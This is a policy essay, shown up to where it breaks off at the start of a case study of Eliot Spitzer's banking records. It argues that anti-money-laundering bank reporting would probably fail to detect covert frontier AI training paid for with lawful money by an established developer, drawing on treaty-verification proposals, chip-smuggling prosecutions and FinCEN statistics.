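# Why financial intelligence cannot detect covert AI training financed through legitimate businesses

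## What financial intelligence is and why it is proposed for policing AI training

Financial intelligence is information that states draw from payments, bank accounts and company ownership records to detect or investigate wrongdoing. Police and prosecutors use it against fraud, corruption, drug trafficking and the financing of terrorism. Most of it comes from banks. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks and some other firms to identify their customers, monitor payments and report suspicions to the state.

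Researchers who study how governments might limit the most advanced AI have also proposed using financial intelligence to help enforce those limits. If states agreed to forbid very large AI training runs, any developers who continued in secret would still have to pay for chips, electricity and staff. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists financial intelligence among ten methods for catching violators, along with satellite images, customs data and whistleblowers. Whether financial intelligence would work depends on what a secret AI project has to buy and what a bank can notice about the purchases.

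### What a large training run requires

Training an AI system means adjusting its internal numerical values, called weights, until it performs well on a large body of data. Developers do this on specialised AI chips, in data centres that hold thousands of them. The processing capacity of these chips is usually called compute. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. According to Wasil and colleagues, the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

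Because chips differ in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. The figures in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues imply that one H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore needs about 10⁹ chip-seconds, which is a little over a day on 10,000 H100s, about twelve days on 1,000, about four months on 100, and two years on 16.

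The chips need a steady supply of electricity to run and to stay cool. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Skilled people are scarcer than power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier development. Counting only the technical staff of the frontier companies gives thousands, and counting every software engineer gives tens of millions.

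Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips sold for about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 10,000 of them would have cost roughly $300 million, not counting the building, power and salaries. A developer can also rent chips from a cloud provider, which produces a recurring bill instead of a hardware purchase.

### The rules that a violator would break

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement restricts or forbids training. Nobody can measure in advance how dangerous a new model will be, so the amount of compute used to train it serves as a stand-in, which Scher and Thiergart themselves call rough. Proposed thresholds vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set a ban, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

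The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest of these thresholds and would also require developers to get approval and accept monitoring for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They argue for caution partly because algorithms keep improving. If past trends continue, reaching the same level of ability will take about a third as many operations each year as the year before. A secret project needs more chips to reach a higher threshold in the same time. In four months, 100 H100-equivalents can reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while reaching 10²⁷ takes 100,000.

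A threshold has little effect unless somebody can check what the chips are doing. The control regime is the set of rules, inspectors and monitored sites through which an agreement would restrict frontier training. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners could keep their chips and continue running existing AI models, but nobody could hold more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips inside these facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten give such a regime three tasks: stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, bring newly made chips into monitored facilities, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Covert training is training above the threshold that a developer hides from the regime, either at a site unknown to the inspectors or at a known site under a false description.

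No agreement forbidding such training is in force. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models trained with more than about 10²⁵ FLOP to notify the EU's AI Office, among other duties, but it does not ban the models. The United States and China, whose participation Scher and colleagues consider essential, are still at the stage of talks. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Their presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that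 use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of the reported terms limits how much compute a developer may use. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, President Trump also opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. The question of whether banks could help catch violators therefore concerns a treaty that governments have not yet written.

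### How a bank's suspicion reaches an investigator

Under the existing AML system, a bank carries out customer due diligence, also called know-your-customer checks, when a company opens an account. It establishes who the customer is, what business it does and who its beneficial owner is, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The bank then monitors the account's payments, largely with software, and compares them with what it expects of such a customer. If a payment looks suspicious and nothing in the customer's file explains it, the bank files a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR), which it must not tell the customer about.

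Suspicious activity reports (SARs) go to the country's financial intelligence unit, a government agency that collects them, compares them with one another and with other records, and may pass what it finds to police or prosecutors. The American unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Wasil and colleagues cite a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's SAR alerted investigators to an international bribery scheme, which led to several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

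The unit receives a report only if a person or a program at the bank finds something odd. Investigators can also start with a suspect and obtain that suspect's bank records, but only if they already have a name.

National borders also limit the chain. A bank reports to the financial intelligence unit of the country where it does business. A foreign government learns of a payment only if that unit shares the report or the money passes through a bank that the foreign government supervises.

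### What the proposals claim

Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could require financial institutions to flag "large or unusual purchases of specialized AI hardware", monitor payments to known makers of AI chips, and compare financial data with customs information. If customs records show more chips entering a region than its declared data centres need, payment records can help identify who bought the surplus.

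Wasil and colleagues class financial intelligence among "national technical means", which a state can use without the consent of the country it suspects. That description fits satellites better than suspicious activity reports (SARs), because a foreign country's banks report to their own government. Wasil and colleagues are also modest about the evidence, calling the American reporting system "potentially adaptable" to undeclared AI development and offering the bribery case as their example of what it can do. But banks already have a duty to look for bribery, which is a crime, whereas a company that buys chips is buying a lawful product. They don't expect any single method to be foolproof, so states would combine several to cover each other's gaps.

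Scher and Thiergart cover financial intelligence in two sentences of a long catalogue of methods. They write that AI projects are very expensive and that covert ones "might leave a substantial money trail", which intelligence agencies could look for in purchases of raw materials, chips and other data centre components. They rate the method's feasibility as high and the time needed as less than a year.

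The "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle, and the year is the time it would take to design the measure and put it in place. The rating does not measure how often the method would find a violator. It also assumes worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart describe their assumptions as very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates. The only earlier work they cite for this entry is the paper by Wasil and colleagues, so the two proposals amount to a single argument.

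Detection is harder against the opponents Scher and Thiergart have in mind, well-resourced states that would spend billions of dollars on AI projects and perhaps billions more on evading verification. Such a government supervises its own banks and financial intelligence unit, and would be unlikely to forward reports about its own secret project. Foreign agencies would have to trace the money in other ways, such as by following payments to chip sellers abroad.

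Most of the other proposals omit financial intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found it in two, those of Wasil and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, and six include satellite surveillance. Koopmanschap and Barten list financial intelligence under the task of bringing new chips into monitored facilities, but not among the ways to find hidden chips.

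The placement makes sense because financial intelligence looks at purchases. If a developer bought its chips years before an agreement, no bank had a reason to flag the payments at the time. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a data centre must be for satellites, aircraft and power monitoring to miss it, but they make no similar estimate for financial intelligence. None of these papers establishes how large a purchase would have to be for a bank to notice it.

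Scher and colleagues list eleven methods for locating chips when an agreement begins, and financial intelligence is not among them. The closest method is supply chain tracking, in which authorities would obtain several years of sales records from chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors. These records show how many chips of each kind a customer bought, whereas a bank often sees only the parties, date and amount of a payment.

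Scher's 2026 paper proposes a different use for financial intelligence. It catalogues 28 mechanisms for verifying a ban on research that would advance frontier AI. This ban would accompany the limit on training. Scher suggests that states might use financial intelligence "to detect AI chip rentals or hiring", but lists this under intelligence gathering on high-risk targets that the authorities already know. For finding unknown projects, Scher lists human sources, intercepted communications and open publications, but not financial records. Investigators would therefore start with an organisation they were already watching and check its accounts for a rental contract or payroll that did not fit its declared work. This claim is narrower than the one Wasil and colleagues make, and more plausible, because nobody at a bank has to become suspicious first.

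Wasil and colleagues also note that buyers could get around their method by using shell corporations, companies that exist mainly on paper and can hide who is buying. Banks have long experience with shell companies, and due diligence requires them to look for the beneficial owner. But the possible violators Scher considers include established AI developers, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, that are well known to the authorities and generally law-abiding. Such a company has its own customers and money, and it pays for compute under its own name. Under the kind of agreement Scher has in mind, it could keep serving its existing models, so it would still have an ordinary reason to pay for chips. If it trained a forbidden model without using a shell company, it is unclear what its bank would find to report.

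## Hidden money, hidden owners and hidden purposes

A company that pays for compute can mislead its bank about where the money came from, who controls it and what it is for. Banks can check the money's origin and ownership against outside records, but they depend mainly on the customer to tell them its purpose. A company that trains a forbidden AI model in its own name and with its own earnings has to lie only about the purpose.

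### How each one looks when hidden

Drug dealers have to hide the origin of their money. Their customers mostly pay in cash, and by the 1980s American banks had to report any cash deposit above $10,000. *Reaching the White Collar Terrorist* (Breinholt, 2004) describes how dealers then split their deposits into amounts below the limit, and how Congress made the splitting itself a crime, called structuring. If someone deposits $9,900 at several banks on the same day, prosecutors can ask a jury to infer that the person was avoiding the report. In source-of-funds checks, banks also ask customers to show where a large sum came from, for example with a sale contract or company accounts.

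A front company hides the owner by trading in its own name on someone else's behalf. In November 2025 US prosecutors announced charges against four people for conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China, through Malaysia and Thailand, without export licences. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the four bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a property deal. Wire transfers of more than $3.89 million from China funded the scheme. No court had tested these allegations when the department announced them.

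To find hidden owners, banks check registers of companies' beneficial owners and sanctions lists, which name people and organisations that banks must not serve. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard for such checks. It tightened its rules on company ownership in 2022, adding definitions that cover nominees, who hold shares or a directorship on someone else's behalf (FATF, 2012).

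According to the indictment, two of the defendants owned and controlled Janford. An ownership register that named them would have been correct, but it would not have shown that the company was buying for someone in China. A useful definition of "owner" therefore has to include any party a company secretly acts for, even one that holds no shares.

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 hid their purpose. Fox (2004), in *The Financial War on Terror and Organized Crime*, puts the cost of the attacks at a little over $400,000, including flight schools and first-class plane tickets. The nineteen men also paid rent, hired cars and bought food, and nobody detected them from these payments. Fox, then the director of FinCEN, explained that "Our system was simply not created to catch those types of transactions." The United States had built its controls mostly around drug money, whereas money for terrorism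 is often clean and often small in amount. An AI developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips, so the point about small amounts does not carry over, but its money can be just as clean.

Banks have no register of purposes to consult. They rely on the purpose the customer declares and on a profile check, which compares payments with the customer's business. A profile check can expose a clumsy lie. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* quotes Greg Kehoe, the US attorney in the Janford case, who asked why a realty company was sending AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand and called it "a round peg in a square hole". But as Breinholt, then a counterterrorism official at the US Justice Department, put it, "Rarely does a financial record, by itself, look suspicious." The check tests only whether the customer's business could explain the payment,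 and a company that already develops AI has an obvious reason to buy chips.

### The eight combinations

Money can be lawful or criminal, the owner disclosed or hidden, and the declared purpose true or false, which makes eight combinations. The table gives an example of each, using companies that buy AI chips. Unlike Janford's, every false purpose in the table fits the customer's business, so a profile check would find nothing odd.

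| Money | Owner | Declared purpose | Example | What a bank would look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Disclosed | True | An honest firm buys chips to run a chatbot | Nothing |
| Lawful | Disclosed | False | An openly financed developer says the same, but trains a forbidden model | Nothing |
| Lawful | Hidden | True | An investor under sanctions secretly owns a real cloud business | The owner |
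| Lawful | Hidden | False | A front company buys chips for a concealed developer | The owner |
| Criminal | Disclosed | True | A fraudster invests the proceeds in a real cloud business | The origin |
| Criminal | Disclosed | False | A fraudster spends the proceeds on a forbidden model | The origin |
| Criminal | Hidden | True | A drug gang owns a real data centre through a nominee | The origin and the owner |
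| Criminal | Hidden | False | A front company spends stolen money on a forbidden model | The origin and the owner |

Six of the eight combinations contain something that AML rules direct a bank to look for, though the bank may still miss it because a nominee can be convincing and a launderer can disguise the source of money well. In the other two, the honest firm and the openly financed developer both pay with lawful money in their own names and give the same explanation for buying chips, so the bank has nothing of that kind to find.

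The last column depends only on the money and the owner, so replacing a true purpose with a false one does not change the bank's task. If a covert developer paid for its chips with the proceeds of fraud, its bank might well discover the fraud, and the project might collapse as a result, but the bank would not have learned anything about the training.

Counterterrorism agencies have partly solved this problem by checking who is moving money rather than why. Angotti and Jannace (2026), in *The Seventh Domain of Warfare*, point out that money-laundering cases generally begin when a bank recognises a suspicious kind of transaction. Many terrorist-financing cases instead begin with a person or organisation that a government has formally designated as terrorist. Fox describes an American system, created after the 2001 attacks, in which FinCEN sends banks names from law enforcement, and the banks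 reply only if they hold a matching account or transaction.

Under a compute agreement, an inspector, an informant or an intelligence service would have to name the suspects, and they would not name an openly financed developer that had raised no suspicion.

### What the law forbids and what a bank can see

American law now covers a good deal of lawfully obtained money spent for criminal purposes. This makes more payments illegal, but it has not made their purposes easier to detect.

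Money laundering in its classic form requires criminal proceeds. Under the main American offence, section 1956 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, prosecutors must show that the money in a domestic payment came from one of a long list of crimes and that the payer knew it came from some crime. They must also show a further element, such as intent to promote another listed crime or knowledge that the payment was designed to disguise the money's source. An openly financed developer that pays a domestic chip supplier out of lawful revenue does not commit this offence, whatever it plans to do with the chips.

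The requirement of criminal proceeds caused problems in terrorism cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Financing* (2005), a survey written for the US Congress, explains that before late 2001 prosecutors found it difficult to use the laundering laws against people who funded terrorism, because the money often came from lawful sources. According to Breinholt, Congress had created the first offence of giving material support to terrorists in 1994. In 2001 it added material support for foreign terrorist organisations to the list of crimes in section 1956. The following year it criminalised providing or collecting funds for terrorist acts, even by foreigners acting abroad. These offences depend on what the money is for, so they apply even when it comes from lawful sources.

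Section 1956 also makes it an offence, under subsection (a)(2)(A), to move funds into or out of the United States "with the intent to promote the carrying on of specified unlawful activity", the statute's term for a list of crimes that extends well beyond terrorism. The offence applies even if the money comes from a lawful source. The Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* (2026) confirms this reading and cites two appeals court decisions for it. Attempts are also covered, and the maximum prison sentence is 20 years.

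The Janford indictment is a likely example. Prosecutors charged money laundering as well as export offences, but their announcement does not allege that the $3.89 million came from crime. The cross-border offence would fit because the money entered the United States from China and smuggling goods out of the country is on the list.

Covert AI training is not on section 1956's list of several hundred crimes, which includes the financing of terrorism and offences concerning atomic weapons. Congress could add it, or a treaty could bring it within the statute. The list covers crimes under foreign law for which a multilateral treaty obliges the United States to extradite or prosecute suspects, provided that the transaction takes place at least partly in the United States. If a large group of states agreed on a compute threshold, made it a crime to exceed it, and included a duty to extradite or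 prosecute, then sending money from the United States to pay for a forbidden run abroad could become money laundering without any change to section 1956. An agreement between the United States and China alone would not have this effect, because it would not be multilateral.

Other countries have their own offences, which FATF's standard is meant to align. The standard covers money laundering, the financing of terrorism and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, and FATF has sometimes extended it by adding another purpose. In 2015, it required countries to criminalise paying for people to travel abroad for terrorist training. Governments that wanted banks everywhere to treat covert AI training as a financial crime would probably have to have it added to the standard in the same way.

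Even with such an offence in place, prosecutors would have to prove intent, and payments seldom prove it. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 overview describes how strict American courts can be. One federal appeals court required either direct proof of an intent to promote the crime or a type of transaction that shows the intent on its face. It said that paying ordinary bills such as payroll, rent and taxes might not be enough, even at a business that often commits fraud. Another appeals court did count a clinic's rent as promoting a crime, because of evidence that the clinic was part of a continuing fraud against Medicare, the public health insurer.

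A covert developer would also have ordinary bills for chips, electricity and salaries. To show what the payments were for, prosecutors would need other evidence, such as records of what the chips had computed, internal messages or a witness. Structuring is easier to prove because the pattern of deposits is both the crime and the evidence for it.

### The argument in three premises

The claim that financial intelligence would miss an openly financed developer rests on three premises:

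1. AML alerts respond to the origin of money, to its owner, or to a departure from the customer's profile.
2. An openly financed developer is normal in all three respects.
3. The forbidden purpose does not change the developer's payments.

If all three are true, a bank cannot use AML alerts to tell an openly financed developer from an honest firm. It might still report the developer by mistake, but it would be just as likely to report an honest firm with the same business.

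The argument needs the third premise as well as the second, because a company can have lawful money, a known owner and years of ordinary trading as an AI business, and still reveal a forbidden run because the run needs far more chips or power than its declared business does. The cost of such a run is therefore the most serious threat to both premises. The first premise is a claim about how banks work, and it would be false if their staff or software regularly picked up other kinds of signs.

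Governments could also make the first premise false by creating a new kind of alert. For example, Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware. These reports would resemble those on cash deposits above $10,000, which, as Breinholt notes, do not mean that the customer has committed a crime.

Cash reports help to catch drug dealers partly because dealers split their deposits to avoid them, which few honest people have a reason to do. An openly financed developer would have no need to avoid a report on chip purchases, because it could explain the purchases as an honest buyer would. The authorities would receive a list of buyers that included the violators. The list could help inspectors, but they would have to identify the violators by other means.

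The argument also applies only to how suspicion begins. Bank records could still help investigators who already suspect a particular company, which is how Scher proposes using them.

### A lawful firm with a secret backer

A hidden owner is harder to tell apart from a hidden purpose when a genuine AI company takes money from an outsider who secretly wants a forbidden model. The company trades lawfully, its registered owners are real people, and it buys what AI companies usually buy. If the backer decides what the chips compute, the company is acting for a concealed party and belongs with the front companies, even if the backer holds no shares. If the backer only lends money and the managers make the decisions, the company is hiding only its purpose.

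A secret backer usually makes a company easier to notice, because the backer has to send it money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes how Hao Global and its associates exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. A bank could have asked who sent that money and why, but that question wouldn't arise for a company spending its own revenue.

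Even when foreign ownership is visible, the use of the chips can remain unknown. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation into US-based companies with Chinese ownership that had obtained advanced AI chips. Some of them then leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia. An accurate ownership record would show a bank the Chinese owner, but not who used the chips afterwards or for what.

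The definition of a hidden owner is hardest to apply when the backer's influence comes through an ordinary commercial contract. The bank would then see a customer paying a supplier, as it would in honest business. In principle the backer is still a hidden owner if it controls the project, but the company's ownership records would not show that control.

### A firm that changes its purpose after buying

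Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips to serve its customers and truthfully tells its bank so. A year later, its managers decide to use the chips for a forbidden training run, as companies do sometimes find new uses for their equipment. The company was the honest firm in the table when it bought the chips, and it became the openly financed developer without making any new payment.

The origin of money is settled by the time someone spends it, and a change in who controls a company usually takes a sale or an agreement that leaves a record. But managers can decide in a single conversation to use equipment they already own for a different purpose. The bank's file would then be out of date, and no transaction would have prompted anyone to revise it.

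The change also matters in law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Instruction* for the cross-border offence requires that the defendant made the transfer for the purpose of promoting one of the listed crimes, which includes making the crime easier or helping to bring it about. Even if covert training were on the list, the purchase of the chips could not meet this test, because nobody was planning a crime at the time. A later transfer could meet it, for example if the company paid a foreign supplier for extra computing after the managers had made their decision. Prosecutors would have to show that the decision came before the transfer, and they could not learn the date of the decision from the payment alone.

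## How a bank decides that a payment is suspicious

The first of the three premises is that banks' AML alerts respond to the origin of money, its owner, or a departure from the customer's profile. Regulations prescribe much of this procedure, so one can follow a company from opening an account to having a payment reported by its bank, and look for a point at which a false statement of its purpose would make a difference.

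### From a new account to a report

An American bank first checks that a new customer exists. Title 31 of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, requires it to collect a company's name, business address and identification number. The bank then verifies these details using documents, such as articles of incorporation and business licences, or its own enquiries, such as a public database search. It also checks the customer against official lists of suspected terrorists. These steps must give it a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer".

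The bank also asks about the business. A cloud company might say that it expects to receive a few million dollars a month from customers and to pay most of it to landlords, electricity suppliers and hardware manufacturers. The bank uses these answers, and its experience of similar companies, to build a customer risk profile, which records what activity to expect and how closely to watch the account.

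Bank software compares an account's payments with a set of rules. One rule might apply to repeated cash deposits slightly below $10,000, another to money that leaves an account as soon as it arrives, and another to a transfer several times larger than the customer's usual ones. Some banks also use statistical models that compare a company with others in its industry. When a payment meets the conditions, the software raises an alert.

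An analyst then reads the customer's file, looks at earlier payments and searches public sources. The analyst may also ask the customer for an invoice or a contract. If there is an ordinary explanation, the analyst closes the alert. If not, the bank considers filing a SAR.

Under section 1020.320 of Title 31, a bank in the United States must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if the bank has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer arranged the transaction to evade the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction of this size that has no apparent lawful purpose, or that is unusual for the customer, if it knows of no reasonable explanation. American law therefore considers a transaction's purpose, but a reasonable explanation is enough to satisfy this part of the test.

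Suppose a cloud company that normally pays its suppliers $2 million a month sends $40 million to a server manufacturer. The software raises an alert because the payment is unusually large. The analyst finds a purchase contract, an invoice that matches the payment and a press release about a new data centre, and closes the alert. These documents could be genuine even if the company intended to use the servers for a forbidden training run. An openly financed developer may set off alerts like any growing company, but the analyst would have the same reasons to close them.

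### What happens to millions of reports

American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports on large cash transactions.

The review does not give the share of SARs that investigators use, but its FBI figures allow a rough estimate for one agency. It counts the SARs that named subjects of FBI investigations in five programmes: complex financial crime, international terrorism, organised drug trafficking, public corruption and transnational organised crime. These counts add up to about 20,000, or 0.4% of the SARs filed that year. The true share of useful reports must be higher, because other agencies search the same database and a SAR may become relevant years after a bank files it.

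The reports look more valuable from the investigators' side. In the FBI's drug trafficking programme, 47.6% of active investigations were linked to a SAR or a cash report. The share was 38.8% for complex financial crime and 15.1% for international terrorism, the lowest of the five programmes.

The criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, gives figures that separate starting a case from supporting one. In 2025, 88.6% of the cases it opened had at least one bank report connected with the main subject, but only 11.7% of its investigations originated in a bank report. SARs accounted for 89.3% of those, so about one investigation in ten began with a SAR. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, estimates that the division carried out 2,631 investigations in 2025, which would mean that about 275 of them began with a SAR. (The institute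 itself treats the whole 11.7% as SARs, whereas FinCEN counts all types of bank report.)

The gap between 88.6% and 11.7% suggests that investigators mostly consult these reports about people they already suspect. Officials searched the database more than 63.9 million times in the year. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 86% said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination, although FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

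Reports triggered by a fixed threshold have a poorer record. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4% of the reports that banks filed on cash transactions above $10,000 from 2014 to 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation, so it covers far more transactions than it once did. Mandatory reports on large chip purchases, which Wasil and colleagues suggest, would be far fewer. But as the price of computing capacity falls, a threshold in dollars would miss larger and larger purchases of compute.

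In April, the American regulator FinCEN (2026) proposed making the system more productive by having banks concentrate more on giving law enforcement useful information and less on technical compliance. The law firm Orrick concluded in *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) that the proposal would leave the essential structure of bank programmes unchanged. Better use of staff might help banks find more launderers and front companies, but it would not give analysts any new information about what a customer's computers are doing.

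### The duty to ask about purpose

The most serious objection to the first premise is that banks already have a legal duty to ask customers about purpose. Recommendation 10 of FATF's international standard requires them to understand "the purpose and intended nature of the business relationship" and to scrutinise transactions to ensure that these are "consistent with the institution's knowledge of the customer, their business and risk profile".

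The American due diligence rule, in section 1020.210 of the eCFR, is similar. It requires banks to have procedures for "understanding the nature and purpose of customer relationships", so that they can draw up each customer's risk profile. Banks must also monitor accounts to report suspicious transactions and, depending on the risk, keep customer information up to date. NCUA's *Customer Due Diligence*, guidance from the regulator of American credit unions, notes that the rule put existing supervisory practice into writing.

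These texts show that the system partly covers false statements of purpose. A company that lies to its bank about its business gives false information in a legally required process, and a bank that discovers the lie has good grounds for a SAR. The objection is correct that banks ask about a company's business, but this would defeat the premise only if they also tested the answer in a way that an openly financed developer would fail.

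The wording of the American rule suggests that a bank does not have to verify a customer's purpose as it verifies identity. The rule lists acceptable identity documents and requires procedures for when the bank cannot verify a customer's identity, including when to refuse an account, close one or file a suspicious activity report. It requires the bank to understand the purpose of the customer relationship, but it contains no procedure for a bank that cannot confirm what the customer has said. This purpose is also only what the customer uses the bank for, such as receiving customers' payments and paying suppliers. A company can describe that accurately while hiding what it does with the goods it buys.

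In the profile check, the bank therefore compares the customer's payments with the customer's own statement. A false statement passes if it would lead the bank to expect the same payments as the true one.

A bank can check whether a company's payments are consistent with its stated business. If a company says it buys chips to serve customers but never receives money from any, the bank could notice. This check would expose a developer with a fake commercial business. It would be much weaker against one with a real and growing business, particularly as AI companies often spend heavily on research before they earn anything from it.

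Banks can also do more than the minimum checks. If a company borrows $300 million to build a data centre, the lender will probably read its customer contracts and may send an engineer to the site. The lender mainly wants to know whether the borrower can repay, so the engineer would check that the building can house and power the chips. A solvent company might satisfy the lender without the lender finding out which computations it planned to run. A company that paid for the data centre from its own revenue would not go through a lender's checks.

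### The same check at the point of sale

Chip sellers could make a similar comparison with better information than a bank has. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Bruna Avellar, an independent researcher, and Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rate ten methods the United States could use to enforce its export controls on AI chips by how reliably each would detect a violation. They rate this comparison, a check on declared use, "Low".

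For this check, the customer declares its line of business, the computations it plans to run and the regions where it will run them. An auditor with local expertise compares the declaration with business registers, annual reports and financial statements. The auditor then certifies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency responsible for export controls, that the use fits the business. For example, if a biological research laboratory uses an unusually large amount of compute, that could be a warning sign of work on weapons.

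The rating is low mainly because a sophisticated buyer could set up or acquire a front company whose stated business would justify the purchase. Official records can also be hard to obtain in some countries, and customers can falsify the records they submit. On the paper's scale, "Low" means that a moderately resourced adversary could defeat the method when it is used alone, although it remains useful for flagging problems. The paper recommends it for customers in places with little risk of chip smuggling, or in combination with other methods.

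The ratings are the authors' own judgements, as they acknowledge, and nobody has tested the method on real violators. The paper also rates two other methods "Medium": enhanced know-your-customer checks, which look for concealed owners and links to restricted organisations, and audits of the compute that cloud companies supply to each customer. It thus rates a check on who the buyer is above a check on whether the buyer's declared use is plausible.

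Avellar and Grunewald considered three kinds of adversary: organisations linked to a state, commercial buyers that use shell companies or intermediaries, and brokers that resell to forbidden customers. An openly financed developer does not quite fit any of these, because it already has a company with a plausible line of business and does not need to acquire one. The check would therefore be even less effective against such a developer than against the buyers they rated it for.

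Unlike a bank, a seller also knows the model and number of chips, the network equipment that came with them and the delivery address. Under existing American guidance, exporters should watch for orders that do not match the buyer's stated needs and should not deliberately avoid learning the intended use. If a check made with all this information is easy to defeat, a bank making the same comparison from an invoice is unlikely to do better.

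### Purposes that leave a pattern in payments

Some illegal purposes show up in payments. FinCEN's *Human Smuggling* (2026) analyses 67,540 reports that American institutions filed from 2023 to 2025 about suspected smuggling of people into or within the United States. The reported transactions totalled more than $4.9 billion.

Money services businesses, such as remittance companies and sellers of money orders, filed about 97% of the reports. Their most common reason for suspicion, cited in 38,683 reports, was that they could not verify a family connection between sender and recipient. Other frequent reasons were transactions that departed from typical patterns (26,614 reports), money sent to places along known migration routes (9,018) and transactions split to avoid record-keeping requirements (7,477). The median amount in these companies' reports was only $3,560, so the payments did not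 attract suspicion because of their size.

Banks and credit unions filed only 2,075 reports, but these covered about $3 billion. The reports described accounts that collected money from many unrelated people, and travel agencies that arranged journeys for migrants. Some agencies were shams, and others were legitimate businesses that may not have known what they were helping with.

In nearly 7% of the reports from money services businesses (about 4,500 reports), the customer admitted that the money would help to smuggle a friend or relative. A clerk may learn the purpose of a payment by asking, if the customer sees no reason to lie. This is an exception to the first premise, but a developer that had hidden a training run from international inspectors would be unlikely to admit it to a bank.

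It is unclear how many of the other reports were correct. Plenty of honest people send money to someone who is not a relative, and FinCEN cautions that the reports may include legal activity. In January 2023 FinCEN sent institutions an alert with a list of warning signs, and the analysis covers reports in which staff used the alert's key term or ticked a box for human smuggling. Many repeated similar language, so the frequency of a warning sign partly reflects the advice staff had received.

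There is some evidence that the reports nonetheless followed real events. The number of reports fell by 62% between 2024 and 2025, as illegal crossings of the south-western border dropped steeply. In May 2025, crossings were 93% lower than a year before. A decline in ordinary remittances or in staff attention might explain part of the fall in reports, but probably not all of it.

The first premise therefore needs amending. Bank alerts also respond to patterns that the authorities have learned to associate with a particular crime, even when the money is lawful and the sender gives a real name. Smuggling produces such patterns because it affects who pays whom, and where. Relatives in the United States pay strangers near a border, often in small sums and along a route that investigators already know. FinCEN drew on thousands of past cases to describe this pattern in an alert, so that clerks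 knew what to look for.

Covert training would give the authorities much less to work with. If the third premise is right, covert training does not change whom a developer pays. No ban is in force yet, so there are no past cases to learn from. The first list of warning signs would be guesswork and would probably borrow from chip smuggling, where newly formed buyers and payments from unexpected countries are common. Those signs point to a hidden owner or destination.

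The only suspicious pattern left might be the cost of the training run, which could be too high for the business paying for it.

### How a governor's bank came to report him

The downfall of Eliot Spitzer, governor of New York, can look like an example of banks finding out what a payment was for. In March 2008 the press revealed that he had been a client of an escort service, the Emperors Club, and that bank reports had helped to expose him. Gordon (2008), a former International Monetary Fund official, reconstructs the events in the law review article *Trysts or Terrorists?*, using press accounts that disagree on some details.

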